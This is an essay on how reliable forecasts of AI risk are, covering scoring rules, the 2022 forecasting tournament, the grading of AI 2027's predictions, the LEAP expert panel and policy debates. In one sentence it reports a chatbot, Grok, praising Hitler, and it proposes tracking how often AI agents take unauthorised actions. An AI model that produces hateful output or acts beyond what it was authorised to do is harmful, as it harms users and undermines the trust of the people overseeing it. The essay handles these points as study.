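A Brier score of zero is perfect, and one is the worst possible. Over ten days, three of them wet, a forecaster who always gives a 30% chance of rain scores 0.21. One who gives 80% on the wet days and 10% on the dry ones scores 0.019. The main alternative, the logarithmic score, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, and the penalty is infinite if an event given a 0% chance happens.

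### Why rare events defeat scoring

Suppose an optimist puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and a pessimist puts it at 3%. Ten years without a catastrophe would do little to show who is right, because the chance of that outcome is 90% on the optimist's estimate (0.99¹⁰) and 74% on the pessimist's (0.97¹⁰). An observer who began by thinking each equally likely to be right should then put the optimist's chance of being right at 55%. The odds in the optimist's favour would reach 20 to one only after almost 150 years without a catastrophe. A catastrophe in the first year would make the odds just three to one in the pessimist's favour.

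Even a forecaster's long record on other questions may not reveal whether they exaggerate small risks. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so a one-in-a-million danger becomes one in a hundred. It would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the accurate forecaster would score better.

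Those totals assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. In a tournament everyone answers the same ones, so the organisers can compare scores question by question. If the other assumptions stay the same, roughly 100,000 forecasts would then be enough with either score, which is still far more than any tournament requires.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring encourages high estimates, because it can penalize underestimating a rare event's probability much more than overestimating it. They note that, strictly speaking, a forecaster can expect the best score by reporting the average of the figures she considers plausible. Someone torn equally between 0.01% and 1% should therefore report about 0.5%, half the high figure but fifty times the low one.

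### The 2022 tournament

The best test so far of people who forecast AI risk is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and experts on particular dangers, answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

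Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
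| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% gives a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gives 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored better, at 0.25. But the four results are not independent, because they all depended on how quickly language models improved, and misjudging that could have made every answer inaccurate.

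The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The forecasters therefore did not consistently underestimate new technology, so raising all their estimates of progress would not correct their errors.

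Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule. The no-change rule cannot predict unprecedented disasters, though it would seem very accurate every year until one happened.

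The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of risk by 2100. In the tournament, the median AI expert had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The record so far gives no good reason to prefer either figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought anyone using such estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that subject experts forecast worse than trained forecasters. The tournament's results weaken that advice, since the experts did as well as the superforecasters overall and were less wrong about AI. But being less wrong about how fast AI will improve doesn't show that the experts can better predict whether it will do harm.

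### AI 2027's dated predictions

The *AI 2027* scenario, in which automated research leads to superintelligence, is easier to check than most because it contains many dates and numbers. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025. They estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted when they averaged over categories, and 75% as fast when they weighted every prediction equally. They prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power.

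Progress fell furthest short of the scenario on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The financial predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

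In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the pace to 70–90%. Part of the rise may come from their dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, which had missed. They thought the scenario had described early 2026, when AI begins to automate coding, very well. Its account of mid-2026 was less accurate. China's government had not, as far as they knew, merged the country's AI projects, and OpenAI and Anthropic had weaker security than the scenario's fictional company.

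The forecasters graded their own predictions, some of which were vague enough to allow generous grading. One reader objected that the scenario predicted "frequently" updated models without defining how often the updates would happen. The reader had imagined daily or weekly retraining, but Lifland and Kokotajlo counted the faster pace of new releases as support for the prediction.

Nearly all the graded predictions concern capabilities, computing power, money or politics. The one most closely related to harm was that, by late 2025, models in public use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as a chatbot unexpectedly telling a user to die. Lifland and Kokotajlo name the "MechaHitler" episode, in which the chatbot Grok praised Hitler, as a possible counterexample, but they could not decide whether it counts because users had partly provoked it. It is too early to grade the scenario's predictions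 about takeover.

The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts and found 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. This record, too, can't show whether the forecasts were well calibrated, because they didn't come with probabilities. Getting 48% fully right would show good calibration if the writers had expected about half their forecasts to come true, but serious overconfidence if they had expected nearly all of them to.

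### Forecasts over ten years or more

Few studies have tested forecasting skill over ten years, which a forecast for 2036 requires. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a review published by the funder Open Philanthropy, found little to learn from past forecasts looking that far ahead. Many were too vague to judge, and few came with probabilities.

In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) assessed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the risk of political changes over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expert knowledge therefore helps with some long-range questions and not others, and nobody has shown whether it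 helps in predicting a coup or an AI takeover.

Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. AI changes fast, so even their better results may overstate how well people can forecast AI harm.

### How far the expert panel has moved

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has existed only since 2025, but its forecasts have already shifted. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, which repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact by 2040. Respondents rated that impact on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

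Near-term forecasts went out of date much faster. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, based on how long the tasks would take a human expert. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. This was more than 80% of the expected gain, with over seven months of the year left. Anthropic had announced the model in April, so forecasters had partly misjudged what AI could already do.

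The panel's longer-term forecasts are also cautious. It defines artificial general intelligence roughly as AI that outperforms a professional in the top 10% at nearly all desk work, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for when is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. For experts, this implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%).

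In November, by contrast, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They had changed their minds quickly. In February, Lifland's median date for AI that fully automates coding was still in the early 2030s. A forecast of harm that depends on such dates can change severalfold within a year, even without new evidence about motives, laws or safeguards.

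### Do the two expert studies agree?

Forecasts can also be tested now by checking whether they are consistent with each other. A catastrophe that kills a million people also kills at least 50, so it can't be more likely than an event that kills at least 50. Yet the Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities alone by late 2030, and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The forecasting panel's answers imply only about a 15.5% chance by 2031 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

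The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap.

| | Delphi study | Forecasting panel | Effect on the Delphi figure, relative to the panel's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths required | More than a million | At least 50 | Lower |
| Financial loss required | More than $100 billion | $100 billion | Almost none |
| Other harms that count | Damage to democracy, privacy and more | None | Higher |
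| What respondents judged | One of 24 kinds of risk over five years | A single event of any kind | Unclear |
| Government and company policy | No new measures against AI risks | Whatever respondents expected | Higher |
| Average | Mean | Median | Probably higher |
| Respondents | Specialists in the risk they rated | A broader group of AI experts | Probably higher |

The difference in policy assumptions could by itself explain the gap between the Delphi and panel estimates. When the Delphi experts assumed pragmatic mitigations, their estimate for each of the two risks fell to 12%, below the panel's figure. The choice of average could matter just as much, since a few very high answers raise a mean far more than a median.

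It also matters whether losses must come from one event. Fraud that costs $20 billion a year would cost $100 billion in five years without any single disaster. The Delphi expert who gave a threshold of $20 billion a year may have been spreading the $100 billion over the period instead of misremembering it.

The gap is wider than it looks because the panel's figure covers AI-driven events of every kind. It should be compared with the chance of a catastrophe from any of the 24 risks, which must be at least 21.5% and is probably higher. Saeri and colleagues also point out that forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of a disaster that kills about 800 million people by 2030 at only 0.01–0.35%. These lower figures do not contradict theirs, because they are for far larger disasters.

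Saeri and colleagues write that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not "calibrated real-world frequencies". They warn that their experts have no track record as forecasters and that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. The differences in the table could account for the whole gap, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Anyone who uses "one in five" to calculate expected harm is therefore treating a summary of opinion, collected under one scenario, as a measured rate.

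### A question about the panel instead of the world

The survey behind the forecasting panel's first report asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The organisers mistakenly reported the average expert's answer, 23%, as the chance that "rapid" progress would best match the world by 2030. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, credits Yarrow Bouchard with finding the mistake.

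The chance an expert gives to rapid progress can differ greatly from the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid". Suppose, using numbers from an example by titotal, that she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it if it is not. If she thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, she should expect 36% of the panel to choose it (0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20). If she expects 23% of the panel to choose it, she must think rapid progress has only about a 4% chance.

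Nobody knows which question respondents thought they were answering. The item was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The organisers corrected the report but defended the design, because people in 2030 may disagree about how fast progress has been, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. titotal agreed that organisers need questions they can score, but recommended also asking for the plain probability.

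Bouchard (2025) mainly criticizes the choice of scenarios in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Respondents had only three options, and even the slow scenario included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less progress had no suitable option, and such an ambitious slow scenario may have raised everyone's expectations.

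The mistake does not affect the panel's later forecasts of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress, because each question specified which scenario to assume. It does affect any estimate that combines those forecasts. With a 23% chance of rapid progress, and slow progress otherwise, the panel's medians imply a 1.9% chance of a global AI-related catastrophe by 2050. With a 4% chance of rapid progress, they imply 1.2%, which is more than a third lower. The organisers were still right that the error did not change their main findings.

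### The case against using risk probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They think these estimates have none of the three things that can justify a probability to a sceptic: past cases, a tested theory or a record of accurate forecasts.

Car insurers can estimate accident rates well from past cases. They use a reference class, which is a set of similar drivers, and choosing a slightly different set might change the estimate by 20%. People forecasting human extinction through AI have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

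A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that destroyed a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. AI risk depends on inventions and political decisions, for which no such theory exists. Readers can then judge a forecast only by the forecaster's record, which is weak evidence of accuracy on rare events. In the 2022 tournament, an AI expert at the upper quartile and a superforecaster at the lower quartile differed at least a hundredfold on extinction risk, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

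The objection is weaker against forecasts of harm by rulers than against forecasts of an AI takeover, because coups, wars and repression have long histories and a takeover has no precedent. AI may still change how often coups, wars and repression happen and how well they succeed. The difficulty of estimating the danger of a takeover also does not make that danger smaller.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that bans companies from releasing their models freely burdens them and owes them a reason they could accept. A guess by a group of experts is a poor reason, especially if the experts lean one way. People who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Election results would soon expose a bias among election forecasters, but there are no comparable events to expose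 a bias among people forecasting AI risk.

They leave aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. But who must justify a policy is a separate question from how large the risk is.

Another difficulty, raised by a reader of the essay, is that a probability of AI disaster means little unless the forecaster also states what companies and governments will do about the danger. Scientists can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to stop it. That assumption has no natural equivalent for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell them.

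Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI a transformative technology in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect the pace of change to be limited more by how quickly people and organisations adapt than by AI's capabilities. They want institutional reform and a broad set of defences centred on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm. They are founding a research organisation to study these limits on change and the prospect of AI improving itself.

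Much of this programme would be useful whether the chance of a takeover is 0.1% or 10%, so governments could adopt it without agreeing on the probability. But the claim that organisations will slow AI's effects is also a forecast. It has more historical support than a forecast of takeover, since companies adopted many earlier technologies slowly, but it could still be wrong if AI systems did the work of adapting organisations to AI.

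### Replies to the sceptics

Governments have to decide how much to spend on a danger even when they can't measure it. A government that spends nothing has treated the risk as too small to matter, even if nobody wrote down a figure. In an exchange on Marcus's blog, a doctoral researcher working on AI risk models argues that the probability of disaster matters only for the particular decisions it affects, and that analysts should start by working out what probability would change each decision.

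A rough forecast can be enough to decide whether a safety measure is worthwhile. If a measure costs $1 million and would halve the chance of a disaster that does $1 billion of harm, it is worth the cost when that chance is above 0.2%. At 0.2%, halving the chance prevents an expected $1 million of harm. People who put the chance at 1%, 10% and 50% should all support the measure. If it costs $50 million, the threshold is 10%, and their disagreement matters. Very uncertain forecasts are therefore a better basis for cheap precautions than for halting AI development.

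Uncertainty also limits what sceptics can claim. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk to humanity's survival. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate that risk, nobody can be confident about which policies raise it. The reader agreed that governments should choose policies that help even if the danger is negligible, but wanted those policies to also work if the danger is high.

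Forecasts without numbers still involve guesswork. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Experts were bewildered, which Narayanan and Kapoor take as evidence that numbers are a poor way to communicate risk. But without the number, nobody would have known that her optimism included a risk many people would find terrifying.

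Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that stating probabilities makes forecasters accountable, because others can check who was right about AI progress. She works for Metaculus, a forecasting website, so she has a stake in the practice, though she recommends using probabilities alongside scenarios and other methods. Her argument is strongest for events that happen soon and often. It is weaker for AI takeovers, because ten years without one would barely help distinguish a yearly risk of 1% from one of 3%.

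Both sides support forecasts of nearer events if the questions are clear and matter in practice. On Metaculus, over 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it nearly useless for policy, because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They preferred forecasts of how AI changes jobs or how much armies spend on it.

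Some questions about harm can already meet that standard. In the panel's ninth wave, the median expert expected the FBI to record $25 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Those forecasts can soon be checked, although the result will mostly test predictions about ordinary criminals. For autonomous AI, companies could publish how many unauthorised actions their agents take per million tasks, and forecasters could predict the next year's rate. Similar questions about rulers will be harder to score, because governments that use AI to watch their citizens rarely publish how many people they watch.
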